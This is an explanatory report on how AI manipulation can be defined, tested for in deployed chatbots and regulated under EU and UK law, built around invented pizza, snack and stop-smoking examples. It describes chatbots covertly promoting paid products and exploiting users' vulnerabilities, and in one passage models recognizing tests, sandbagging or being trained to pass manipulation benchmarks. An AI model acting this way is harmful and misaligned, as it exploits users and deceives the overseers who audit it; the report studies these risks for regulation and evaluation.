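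On this account, the app manipulated the nurse if she had resolved to stop ordering takeaway and the pizza message wore her down, but not if she just wanted a pizza. In the earlier invented example, 75 of the 90 tired customers who ordered pizza regretted it, so the same message might have manipulated most of them and helped the other 15. The stop-smoking message is manipulation only if it makes the smoker more afraid than the facts justify.

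Michael Klenk, another philosopher, looks instead at the influencer's attitude, and argues that people manipulate when they do not care whether their method shows the other person any reason to act. This fits the pizza software well, because the company selects messages only by how much they sell. It would also apply to a stop-smoking chatbot whose designers trained it to raise quit rates by any means that worked.

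Some philosophers have given up on a strict definition. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that influence can be more or less manipulative, depending on how closely it resembles clear cases of manipulation. The resemblance is closer if, for example, the influence exploits psychological weaknesses, lacks transparency or has effects that the person doesn't want. This matches how people use the word, but a regulator would still have to decide how much resemblance to allow.

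### Four features of AI manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four features that a definition of manipulation might include (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and explains why each is difficult to use.

A system has an incentive to change something about a person if the change would earn it more reward in training. One way to find such incentives is to draw a diagram of causes and look for a path from the system's action to its reward that runs through the person:

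message → how tempted the nurse feels → order → reward

An incentive to manipulate doesn't prove that a system manipulates, because the system may never learn to act on it. A language model can also copy manipulation from its training data, which includes novels and web pages that depict manipulative people, so looking only at the goal a company sets can miss it.

Intent means that the system reliably acts on the incentive, rather than producing the behavior by accident. Covertness separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion. People who know about an influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. But users may not know how a system decides, how its developers trained it, or whether it is operating at all, among other things, and Carroll and colleagues don't think any one of these is always the one that matters most.

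Measuring harm, like measuring the effect of a food advertising ban, requires a difficult estimate of what would have happened otherwise. To estimate how much a news app shifts its readers' politics, researchers might compare it with a feed in date order, a competitor's app or no app at all. Even with a good estimate, people will disagree about whether the shift was harmful.

A cautious lawmaker might require all four features. The pizza software clearly has an incentive, but its intent, covertness and harm are all disputable. The snack recommendation would count as manipulation if the bar sets back the user's diet, but the stop-smoking message would not, because it is open and helps the smoker.

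### Harmful processes and harmful outcomes

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written by a team mainly from Google DeepMind, instead focuses on what a model writes. It defines an output as manipulative if three conditions are met. The output must be likely to shape, reinforce or change what people believe, prefer or do. It must do so by exploiting mental shortcuts and biases, or by misrepresenting information. And it must be likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves.

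Process harm is damage to someone's decision-making, and outcome harm is whatever goes wrong afterwards. Either can occur alone. Honest arguments for a healthier diet might lead someone into an eating disorder, which is outcome harm without process harm. An invented health scare is a process harm even if it gets someone to exercise. Outcomes are harder to judge in advance, because advice to count calories can help one user and endanger another who is already underweight.

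The team also ranks techniques by their risk of process harm, though it says the ranking isn't exact. Deception and strategies such as fearmongering rank highest, and personalization ranks lowest. Matching reasons to a person can be part of good persuasion, such as giving someone with a history of burnout arguments for taking a break. Personalization becomes more dangerous when it strengthens another technique, for example by aiming frightening messages at anxious people.

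By this definition, the stop-smoking message is fair as long as its figures are accurate, even if it is closely tailored to the smoker. The snack recommendation is manipulative because it doesn't mention the sugar and hides the payment. The pizza message is probably manipulative too, because it combines an appeal to tiredness with a 15-minute deadline.

But suppose the app sent only "Pizza, free delivery" at 10:45 p.m. The text would contain nothing manipulative, though the software would still have picked the nurse's weakest moment. El-Sayed and colleagues treat timing as a condition that can make people easier to persuade, not as a technique. A definition of manipulative outputs can therefore fail to cover a system that manipulates through timing.

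*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) built on this work at the same company. Under its definition, manipulation always involves process harm but only sometimes outcome harm, whereas the EU's AI Act bans manipulation only when it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The earlier team had expected harmful processes to lead to harmful outcomes. In the later experiments, with 10,101 people, how often a model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it changed people's beliefs or behavior. The experiments measured change rather than serious harm, so this doesn't refute the earlier expectation, but it suggests that a model can use manipulative techniques with little effect.

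*CogManip* (2026) replaces the general definition with 15 strategies in three groups: distorting information, exploiting emotions and concealing strategic aims. A list is easier to apply than a general definition, but it can't include techniques nobody has thought of yet.

### Where the definitions disagree

The table shows whether each case is manipulation under six of these approaches.

| Approach | Pizza message | Snack recommendation | Stop-smoking message |
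|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes, if the company meant to hide why it chose the moment | Yes | Only if the smoker doesn't know how it uses his fears |
| Hidden objective (*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*) | No | Yes | No |
| Inducing a mistake (Noggle) | Only if the nurse acts against her own judgment | Yes, if the user thinks the bar suits a diet | Only if it exaggerates the danger |
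| Disregard for reasons (Klenk) | Yes | Yes | Only if designers accept whatever works |
| All four features listed by Carroll and colleagues | Disputed | Yes, if it harms the user | No |
| Harmful process (El-Sayed and colleagues) | Probably, because of the wording | Yes | Only if it exaggerates the danger |

The snack recommendation can count as manipulation under all six approaches because it has nearly every suspicious feature. The chatbot hides its goal, leaves out important facts and works against the aim the user has just described.

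The pizza message has fewer of these features, so whether it counts as manipulation depends on which one a definition requires. Under different definitions, an investigator might need records of how the software times its messages, the nurse's account of her evening, or only the text of the message. A company could be guilty under one definition but not another on the same facts.

### What intent can mean for software

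Nobody at the delivery company decided to exploit tired people, and the software has no wishes of its own. But researchers have proposed tests of intent that don't require a human-like mind. Carroll and colleagues describe one in which a system intends an action if it took the action, could have done something else, and expected the action to serve its goal at least as well as any alternative.

The pizza software meets all three conditions. It sent the pizza message, it could have sent the salad message, and its data showed that the pizza message sold better to tired customers. But the software also passes the test when it sends rested customers the salad message, which sells better to them. Passing therefore shows that the software aims to get orders, which was already clear, but not that it aims to target weakness. A stricter test also requires that a system can observe the result it intends.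 The software can observe an order but not whether someone's judgment failed.

*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) suggests a more practical distinction between manipulation that happens by chance and a systematic pattern that produces a particular outcome. One guilt-inducing sentence from a chatbot might be an accident. But if the chatbot does this whenever users try to leave, and those users stay longer, the pattern is evidence of intent in this sense.

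The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other ways to deal with the problem that software may lack intent. Philosophers could say that manipulation doesn't require intent, or that software manipulates only in a looser sense. They could also hold designers responsible if they didn't take enough care to prevent it. This last option applies well to companies that run their own tests. If a company has seen that an urgent message works mostly on customers at the end of a long shift and still sends it, people at the company made that decision.

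### Does disclosure remove manipulation?

If manipulation has to be hidden, a chatbot should stop being manipulative once it discloses its objective, for example by saying "the maker of this bar pays us to recommend it." Under a definition based on misrepresentation, its recommendation would still be manipulative if it misled a dieter by not mentioning the bar's sugar.

A full disclosure for the pizza message might read, "We sent this now because people like you order more at this hour." The nurse would then know about the influence, but she would still be tired. In Noggle's account, the app could manipulate her anyway if she ordered against her better judgment. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* similarly argues that secrecy is an imperfect guide to manipulation, although more secrecy tends to mean more manipulation.

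People may also see a disclosure without taking it in. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, readers who received the warning and "Sponsored" labels scored 35% on a measure of how accurately they identified the promoted books, compared with 18% for readers who did not. When the researchers later revealed which books were sponsored, the share of readers who kept their book fell about as much in the labeled group as in the other groups whose chatbot tried to persuade them. Readers who had fully understood the labels should have had less reason to change their minds.

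Disclosure may do more when it prompts users to act. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short extra instruction from the user removed the bias toward sponsored products in all twelve models tested. A dieter could ask for a table of snacks and their sugar content. But users have to know to ask, and according to the paper, educating them isn't a solution when the sponsored products are harmful.

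### Can helpful influence be manipulative?

In most of these accounts, an act can help someone and still be manipulation. The friends who secretly posted articles about calories helped the drinker keep a resolution, but Susser and colleagues say they manipulated the drinker. The encyclopedia describes someone who uses a manipulative trick to stop a friend from returning to an abusive partner. Many people would call the trick justified, but would also think an honest way of helping would be better, if one existed. Philosophers express this by calling manipulation wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an action but other reasons can outweigh it.

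The philosopher Anne Barnhill has defined manipulation as influence that typically works against the person's own interest, which would exclude most well-meant tricks. Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation isn't wrong in itself, but only when it infringes some other right.

Whether the health service's chatbot manipulates people depends heavily on consent. Carroll and colleagues point out that people can ask to be influenced, for instance by asking a recommendation system to get them interested in mathematics. A smoker who signs up for messages that play on his fears has agreed to that method. He hasn't agreed to the chatbot telling him his cancer risk is twice what it is, and the exaggeration stops him from deciding based on the facts. It may still help him live longer, so a definition based on outcomes would not count it as manipulation, but one based on process would.

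### A definition or a proxy rule?

Food regulators avoid all these questions. An official can apply the UK rules without asking what anyone intended or felt. The pizza message is legal because it is the app's own notification. The paid snack recommendation is probably illegal if the snack bar belongs to one of the 13 listed groups, because the bar fails the nutrient test. The rules don't cover the stop-smoking message because it doesn't promote food.

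The main argument for doing the same with AI is that manipulation is hard to prove. Susser and colleagues call manipulation a "success concept", meaning that it happens only if the attempt works. Proving it would require evidence about both the manipulator's intentions and the target's decision, which they acknowledge may be impossible to get. They therefore concentrate on practices that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people. Even that standard is hard to apply to personalized messages. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Willis, who argues that courts can't easily ask how a reasonable person would react to an ad designed for one individual at one moment, and that companies may not be able to recover what they showed. In 1978 the Federal Trade Commission had to deal only with ordinary television commercials, and it still failed to establish that advertising to children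 was unfair before Congress intervened.

A proxy rule, however, can miss the wrong that people care about. If the manufacturer cut the bar's sugar from 35.7 to 27 grams per 100 grams, the bar would pass the nutrient test, and the chatbot could secretly promote it to the dieter without breaking the food rules. Proxy rules can also block harmless uses. A ban on fitting messages to people's fears would stop an insurer from frightening anxious customers, but it would also stop the health service's chatbot. And a proxy based on products wouldn't cover a chatbot that changes someone's politics.

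A definition covers these cases, and it gives developers something to train their models against. Writing one doesn't require settling the philosophical argument first. Sunstein, who supports a legal right against manipulation, thinks an approximate definition is enough if it identifies the forms governments should regulate. Barnhill suggests skipping the general term for many practical purposes and asking which feature of an influence is objectionable.

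That suggests lawmakers can use a definition to decide what they want to prevent, then write rules about things officials can check. To address the snack recommendation, they could ban undisclosed payment, which an investigator can find in a contract. For the pizza message, they could ban late-night promotions of unhealthy food. This ban would protect the nurse from orders she would regret, though she would also miss discounts on the others. It would also apply to a plain "Pizza, free delivery" message, which an inspector looking only for manipulative wording would let through.

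## How can manipulation be tested for in a deployed model?

An investigator might suspect that a chatbot steers dieters toward a sugary bar whose maker pays for recommendations. She could read its replies for manipulative wording, ask it the same question while posing as a dieter and then as someone else, measure how it changes people's choices, or examine the company's records. Each method would miss some evidence that another would find.

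### Grading what a model writes

Reading thousands of replies takes a long time, so researchers usually have a second AI model, the grader, check each one for listed techniques. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts, written partly with the help of language models, to provoke six "dark patterns", or designs that steer people against their intentions. One prompt comes from a lonely person who has had a rough day and could use a friend, and the grader checks whether the reply fosters a friendship that could keep the user coming back. Other prompts ask the model to correct the grammar of a sentence expressing an opinion, to test whether it quietly changes the meaning.

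The graders found dark patterns in 48% of conversations with 14 models, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. These models are old, and the prompts are designed to provoke the behavior, so the figures don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. One category, harmful generation, also has little to do with manipulation. For example, it counts cases where a user asks for an essay in favor of starvation diets and the model writes one.

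Kran and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the graders agreed with three people who labeled 1,680 examples. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The three graders scored between 0.70 and 0.75 overall. They scored highest, at least 0.90, on harmful generation, which is the category least about manipulation, but only 0.42 to 0.56 on changed meanings. For sycophancy, which here means dishonestly reinforcing a user's beliefs, one grader scored 0.27 and another 0.73.

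Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a similar experience with a grader they built to detect eight techniques, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples labeled by outside experts, but only 57% of the time on harder examples that an earlier grader had flagged. In a small sample of the hard cases, the experts agreed with the grader only slightly more than chance (0.15 on a scale like kappa), and they agreed with ordinary people no more than chance (−0.05). If people can't agree on whether a reply is manipulative, it is unclear what a correct grade would be.

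Even the better result could produce mostly false alarms. The published figures imply that the grader caught about 94% of manipulative replies and wrongly flagged about 5% of clean ones. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 replies from a deployed chatbot are manipulative. The grader would flag

94 + 0.05 × 9,900 = 589 replies

and only 94 of them, or 16%, would be manipulative. People could check the flagged replies, but they would disagree about many of them.

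The measured rate of manipulation also depends on the grader. *Just Ask for a Table* had three models judge the same 1,000 replies from a flight-booking assistant, and they found that it recommended a sponsored flight in 47%, 65% and 71% of them. In an early version of the test, a grader ran out of space before giving an answer, and the rate came out at 4.7%. A regulator using this kind of test would have to specify the grader and its settings, much as food regulators specify a nutrient formula.

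### The same request from different users

A paired-user test sends a model the same request twice and changes only what the user says about themselves. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published example in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*. They told 23 models to act as flight-booking assistants and to favor certain airlines, but did not require it. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative. Details such as the user's occupation suggested whether they were rich or poor.

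On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to richer users and 48.6% to poorer users. Gemini 3 Pro's rates were 74% and 27%, while Claude 4.5 Opus treated the two groups almost alike. The test shows that models adjust a sales pitch to the user, although here the difference favored poorer users.

For the snack chatbot, a tester could write 400 different snack requests and send each one with and without the sentence "I'm on a diet". Suppose the results are as follows.

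| Version of the request | Sponsored bar | Another snack | Share sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "I'm on a diet" | 132 | 268 | 33% |
| Without it | 104 | 296 | 26% |

The gap is 7 percentage points. If the two sets of replies were unrelated, the standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance, would be

√(0.33 × 0.67 ÷ 400 + 0.26 × 0.74 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.032

or 3.2 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from 0.7 to 13.3 points, so it barely excludes zero.

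The replies are related, though, because each request appears in both versions. Suppose that in 52 pairs only the dieter got the sponsored bar, in 24 only the other user did, and in the remaining 324 the two versions had the same result. Only the 76 pairs that differ provide evidence of a gap, and the standard error becomes

√(52 + 24 − 28² ÷ 400) ÷ 400 ≈ 0.0215

where 28 is the difference between 52 and 24. The interval narrows to between 2.8 and 11.2 points. Matching the requests removes some of the noise, since some requests invite a cereal bar whoever sends them.

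Small gaps need much larger tests. Using the same rule of thumb as for the delivery notifications, detecting a gap of 2 points when the sponsored share is about 30% takes

16 × 0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 0.02² = 8,400

replies to each version. With matched requests, about 3,800 pairs would be enough if the two versions still differed in 19% of cases. Software can send that many requests without putting anyone at risk. Small tests can easily miss real differences. When *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the flight test, all ten open models (models whose trained weights are public) favored the sponsored flight more with richer users. But there were only 100 replies per model, and just three of the gaps, all above 20 points, were statistically significant.

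A gap between how often the model recommends the sugary bar to dieters and to other users doesn't prove manipulation. A good assistant should answer dieters differently, ideally by recommending the bar to them less often. If it recommends the bar to them more often, it may have mistaken a fruit bar for diet food. The tester can check by removing any mention of payment from the model's instructions and repeating the test. If the gap stays the same, the sponsorship probably isn't causing it.

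A test of this kind can also miss harm that affects everyone equally. In another part of *Just Ask for a Table*, models instructed to promote payday lenders replied to a user in financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a lender in all 200 replies, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Comparing two groups of distressed users would have shown almost no gap. Testers therefore need to report how often a model makes a harmful recommendation and how much that rate differs between users.

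### Tests with simulated and real people

Grading replies and comparing users can't show whether anyone's mind changed. Some researchers use AI models to play the people being persuaded. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models could influence simulated people with different personalities in nearly 700 debates, counseling sessions and everyday requests, such as asking for a ride to the airport. A language model played each person from a written profile and also scored the conversations. Letting the persuading model read the profile raised its average persuasion score by 18%.

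That figure is probably too high for real people, for whom tailoring usually added little. The simulated person consists largely of the profile, so a persuader that reads the profile knows almost everything about them. Han and colleagues checked the method by having five people hold 50 conversations with a model and comparing the scores with those of simulated versions of the same people. The scores correlated only moderately, at 0.45 to 0.50. Because the benchmark measures skill at persuasion, a model could also score well by making honest arguments.

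*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) warns that simulated users are not reliable stand-ins for people in general. The Google DeepMind study supports this. When its researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, it used them in 64.5% of replies to simulated users but 30.3% of replies to real ones. When the model had only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive, the rates were 22.3% and 8.8%.

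In the experiments with real people, the control group read cards arguing for one side instead of talking to Gemini 3 Pro. The table shows the share of people who moved at least halfway from their starting view to complete agreement with the side the cards or the model promoted. It covers only people who were neutral or already leaned that way.

| Subject | Read cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model also told to manipulate |
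|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Public policy | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Health supplements | 58% | 50% | 59% |

A company that tested only health advice might conclude that its model was no more persuasive than a set of cards. Results for people in India also differed significantly from those for people in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

The experiment can't show how much of the change came from manipulation, because even an honest conversation might persuade more people than cards do. The instruction to manipulate made a significant difference for investments and supplements but not for public policy. In the policy conversations, people were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt. Those appeals may have put people off, or the model may have used them mostly on people who were already resisting.

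Ethics also limits these experiments. Researchers can't let a model talk people into real losses, so the participants chose between invented funds and supplements with a small bonus at stake. The researchers also didn't look for especially vulnerable people.

### Auditing the records

None of these tests would catch the plain "Pizza, free delivery" message sent when a tired nurse is least able to resist it. An auditor would need the delivery company's logs of who received each message, when they received it, and what they ordered, along with the results of any tests in which the company withheld messages from some customers. If the messages increased orders more late at night than at other times, the auditor could ask the customers who ordered then whether they regretted it.

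For a chatbot, the auditor would also need to see the company's hidden instructions and know of any payments tied to its recommendations. Salvi and colleagues point out that outsiders struggle to audit these systems without access to the systems' objectives and logs. Kran and colleagues could not systematically test the private instructions that companies add to their chatbots. According to *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), most research on AI product recommendations uses researchers' own questions and tests models through the interface for software developers, not the app that customers use.

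Chat logs can reveal customers' illnesses and debts, and an audit is only as reliable as the logs the company keeps. A company could let auditors analyze the logs on its own computers and take away only totals. That would protect customers' privacy, but the auditors would still have to check that the logs were complete.

### Can a company learn to pass?

A cereal bar contains the same amount of sugar in a laboratory as in a shop, but a model may answer a tester differently from a customer. The simplest reason is that a model tested through the developer interface runs without the company's instructions. The model may also have changed since the test. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight about 71% of the time in Wu and colleagues' experiment but 45% of the time when the experiment was repeated, probably because OpenAI had updated the model.

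More capable models may also recognize a test and behave better during it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance by a model, as a risk the company is still researching. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* tracks stealth and situational awareness, including a model's ability to recognize its circumstances. Testers can make a test harder to recognize by basing it on real customers' requests and sending it through the ordinary app.

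Companies can also train a model to pass the test. Kran and colleagues suggest training models against DarkBench to remove dark patterns, and they cite research on models that in effect cheated on safety benchmarks because they had trained on them. Food companies similarly change recipes to barely pass the nutrient model, but a bar with 27 grams of sugar instead of 28 does contain less sugar. A model that learns to avoid the phrases a grader catches may be just as manipulative as before. Testers can make a test harder to train for by keeping some prompts secret, replacing them regularly, and checking what customers do as well as what the model writes.

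### What the laboratories have promised

The leading AI laboratories disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the severe risks they track. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models whose manipulative abilities someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) called the threshold "exploratory". The current version of the framework, from April 2026, keeps it alongside the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk criticizes the framework for relying on the company's own judgment with little outside accountability.

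OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), adopted that April. Its first framework, from late 2023, had tracked persuasion as one of four main risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that, to be tracked, a risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other measures, including its published rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

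*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on the blog thezvi, objects that OpenAI no longer lists persuasion even among the risks it marks for further research. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI may now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

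OpenAI's five criteria make sense for a cyberattack but are a poor fit for harm that builds up slowly. Junk food marketing would not meet them either, since no single ad does severe or irreversible damage. Google's threshold is also too high to catch a chatbot that sells dieters a few more cereal bars. Both companies' measures deal largely with outsiders misusing a model, but this chatbot would be doing what its owner wants. Users would have to rely on the company's advertising policy for protection, such as OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

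## What does the law already forbid AI systems to do?

The EU has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, and older laws on advertising, privacy and consumer protection also apply to chatbots. Most of these laws would prohibit a chatbot from hiding that a company paid for its recommendation, but few would prohibit a truthful message sent when a user is vulnerable.

### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

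Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some AI practices throughout the EU. Clause 5(1)(a) covers manipulation in general, and 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of certain vulnerable groups. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) explain how officials should interpret these clauses, though courts may disagree.

Clause (a) applies only if the AI system uses a technique that is subliminal (below conscious awareness), purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The Commission reads "purposefully" to include systems that learned a manipulative technique in training without anyone intending it, so the delivery company couldn't defend the pizza message by pointing out that nobody told its software to look for tired people. The company would have a better defense if the manipulation was incidental and it had taken reasonable steps to prevent serious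 harm.

The technique must also distort someone's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, causing them to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have. The Commission borrows here from consumer law, where the test is whether a practice is likely to change an average person's decision. When a message is tailored to one person, officials may instead consider how it could affect that person. This partly answers the worry that courts can't judge how a reasonable person would react to an ad made for someone else.

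Finally, the distorted behavior must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Officials should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether small effects add up. Bruises or temporary discomfort usually don't qualify. The Commission's example of significant harm is a heart attack caused by a well-being chatbot that pushes a user to exercise without rest or water.

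| Element | Pizza message | Paid snack recommendation | Stop-smoking message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Arguably manipulative, because it exploits tiredness | Deceptive, because it hides the payment | None, if the figures are accurate |
| Impaired decision | Arguable for customers who regret ordering | Likely, because the dieter lacks key facts | No |
| Significant harm | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |

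The harm element is the hardest to prove. In the invented figures used earlier, the late-night message raised the nurse's chance of ordering from 10% to 25%. If the app sent it on 150 nights a year, the expected number of extra orders would be

150 × (0.25 − 0.10) = 22.5

A regulator could argue that 22 extra pizzas a year, repeated across a million customers, is significant. The company would reply that no single customer suffers much. Food research suggests that causation would also be hard to prove. Even with hundreds of thousands of children's records, economists struggled to say how much Chile's whole law had changed the children's weight, and this regulator would have to isolate the effect of one app's notifications.

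The snack recommendation has the same problem, since one cereal bar does little harm. The case would be much stronger if the user had told the chatbot they were diabetic.

### The ban on exploiting vulnerable groups

Clause (b) forbids AI systems that exploit a vulnerability someone has because of their age, disability or "specific social or economic situation", even without a manipulative technique or an impaired decision. The resulting behavior must again cause significant harm or be likely to. The European Commission counts everyone under 18 as a child, and accepts that debt or temporary unemployment can qualify as an economic situation. Its clearest commercial example is software that aims ads for predatory loans at people in poor neighborhoods who are in financial trouble.

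Loneliness doesn't count as a vulnerability under clause (b), because anyone can be lonely, though clause (a) may still apply. The same reasoning would exclude the nurse's tiredness. Clause (b) would protect a 15-year-old who received the pizza message, but the regulator would still have to show significant harm.

### Has anyone enforced the bans?

National authorities enforce Article 5, and anyone can complain to them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission wants officials to interpret the bans narrowly because the penalties are so large.

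There appear to have been no public cases under either manipulation clause by early December 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described a dispute over another matter as the first test of the EU's AI rules.

Lawmakers have also amended Article 5 to ban supplying or using AI that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026 (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Officials can enforce it by examining the image and asking for proof of consent. They don't have to show that the image changed anyone's behavior or caused significant harm.

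### Weaknesses found in one person

Tegan Cohen, a law lecturer at Queensland University of Technology, made the strongest early criticism of the manipulation bans in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Commission's draft covered only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people vulnerable because of age or disability. Cohen argued that it treated everyone else as able to resist covert influence. Machine learning is dangerous because it can find a weakness in one person, such as a lapse of attention when tired, and adapt to it.

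Cohen also objected to measuring influence against an average person. Legal standards like the "reasonable person" are meant to ignore individual quirks, whereas manipulative software works by finding them. But Cohen also saw that if the law judged every case by its effect on the individual, a company might be liable for a lapse of attention it had nothing to do with. This problem is smaller when a company has tested its messages and knows which customers they work on.

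The final text answers part of the objection by adding manipulative and deceptive techniques to clause (a), so a regulator can now pursue software that exploits a weakness found in one person. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that this ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate. The guidelines also allow officials to consider the individual instead of the average person.

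Clause (b), however, still covers only listed categories of vulnerability. These now include social and economic situation, but Cohen had already considered a proposal to add this and said it didn't affect the argument. Cohen also thought the harm requirement would be a major hurdle. The draft covered only physical and psychological harm. The final text adds financial harm, but it also requires the harm to be "significant". The draft wouldn't have covered the pizza message because tiredness wasn't on the list, and the final law probably doesn't cover it either, because one pizza doesn't do significant harm.

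### EU limits on profiling and unfair selling

Two bans in the EU's Digital Services Act resemble food marketing rules in that officials can enforce them without proving harm. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes both. Online platforms may not use profiling to choose ads for users they know with reasonable certainty to be minors. They also may not choose anyone's ads using profiles based on sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions.

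These bans leave gaps that matter for AI. They apply to online platforms, which publish what their users post, and a chatbot that answers one person in private probably isn't a platform. Tiredness isn't sensitive data, although a remark about a diet might be if it reveals something about health. The ban on profiling minors doesn't stop a company from showing them ads matched only to the subject of a conversation.

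The EU has used other parts of the Act against designs that keep people hooked. In February 2026 the European Commission (2026) reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, citing features including its push notifications and highly personalized recommendations. That case is about platform design, but it shows that regulators can object to a system of notifications without finding manipulative wording in any single notification.

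EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Cohen cites official advice that targeted ads can count as such decisions if they rely on knowledge of people's vulnerabilities. But the right does not apply if the person consents, and few people read what they are consenting to.

Consumer law is more useful against the snack chatbot. The 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive selling by any business. Hiding a paid promotion is misleading, and a regulator only has to show that it would probably affect an average consumer's decision. The paid snack recommendation is therefore probably illegal throughout the EU. The truth of the chatbot's remarks about fruit and fiber wouldn't be a defense, because the EU's highest court has held that accurate information can still mislead.

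The pizza message is harder to challenge legally. The directive always forbids false deadlines, so the app would break the law if its "15 minutes" restarted every night. A real deadline is legal unless the message as a whole puts undue pressure on the user.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* on November 11, 2026. It would replace the 2005 directive and add rules on manipulative design, influencers and personalization. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have not yet taken positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force.

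Any business with an online interface would have to avoid designs likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The bans on using profiling to advertise to minors, and on using sensitive data to profile people for advertising, would extend beyond platforms. The Commission itself could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some cross-border violations.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal would also treat a decision to keep using a service as a commercial decision. A regulator could then challenge a companion chatbot for acting hurt when a lonely user says goodnight, even if the user never bought anything.

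The most important change for the tired nurse is to the definition of vulnerability. The current directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity. The proposal adds any circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome this as recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. But a bereavement would meet the test more easily than tiredness after a twelve-hour shift.

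The proposal does not include a general ban on personalized ads that exploit people's vulnerabilities. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, such a ban was part of the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment, but it doesn't appear in the article on advertising. That ban would have come closest to addressing Cohen's argument.

Critics disagree about whether the proposal does too much or too little. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026), a statement from the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the proposal duplicates laws companies already follow. The rules do overlap somewhat, but the Digital Services Act doesn't cover most businesses that aren't platforms, including a delivery company's own app. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) welcomes the proposal but argues that it still relies too much on users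 to protect themselves.

### Do the UK food rules cover a chatbot?

The UK ban covers only paid online ads, so whether it applies to a chatbot's recommendation depends largely on who pays whom. None of the rulings described earlier involved a chatbot.

The ban probably applies if the manufacturer of the fruit and nut bar pays a chatbot's operator to recommend the bar by name, since one of the 13 groups covers sweet biscuits and bars made from nuts, seeds or cereal. It probably still applies if the manufacturer pays a commission on each sale instead of a fee.

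If a supermarket's own chatbot recommends the bar and no manufacturer has paid for the recommendation, the exemption for companies' own media probably applies. If a general chatbot recommends the bar because of praise in its training data, the recommendation isn't advertising.

A harder case is the growing trade that Kopp calls Generative Engine Optimization, in which firms help brands get AI systems to recommend them. A snack company might pay a consultant to fill the web with pages that chatbots are likely to repeat, without paying a chatbot's operator for an ad. The food rules probably don't cover this, though it could work as well as a paid recommendation.

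General consumer law fills part of the gap. Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for unfair practices, including hidden advertising, without going to court first. UK law also recognizes that people's circumstances can make them vulnerable, so the nurse has a better argument than under the EU's AI Act. She would still need to show that the app treated her unfairly.

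### What American law covers

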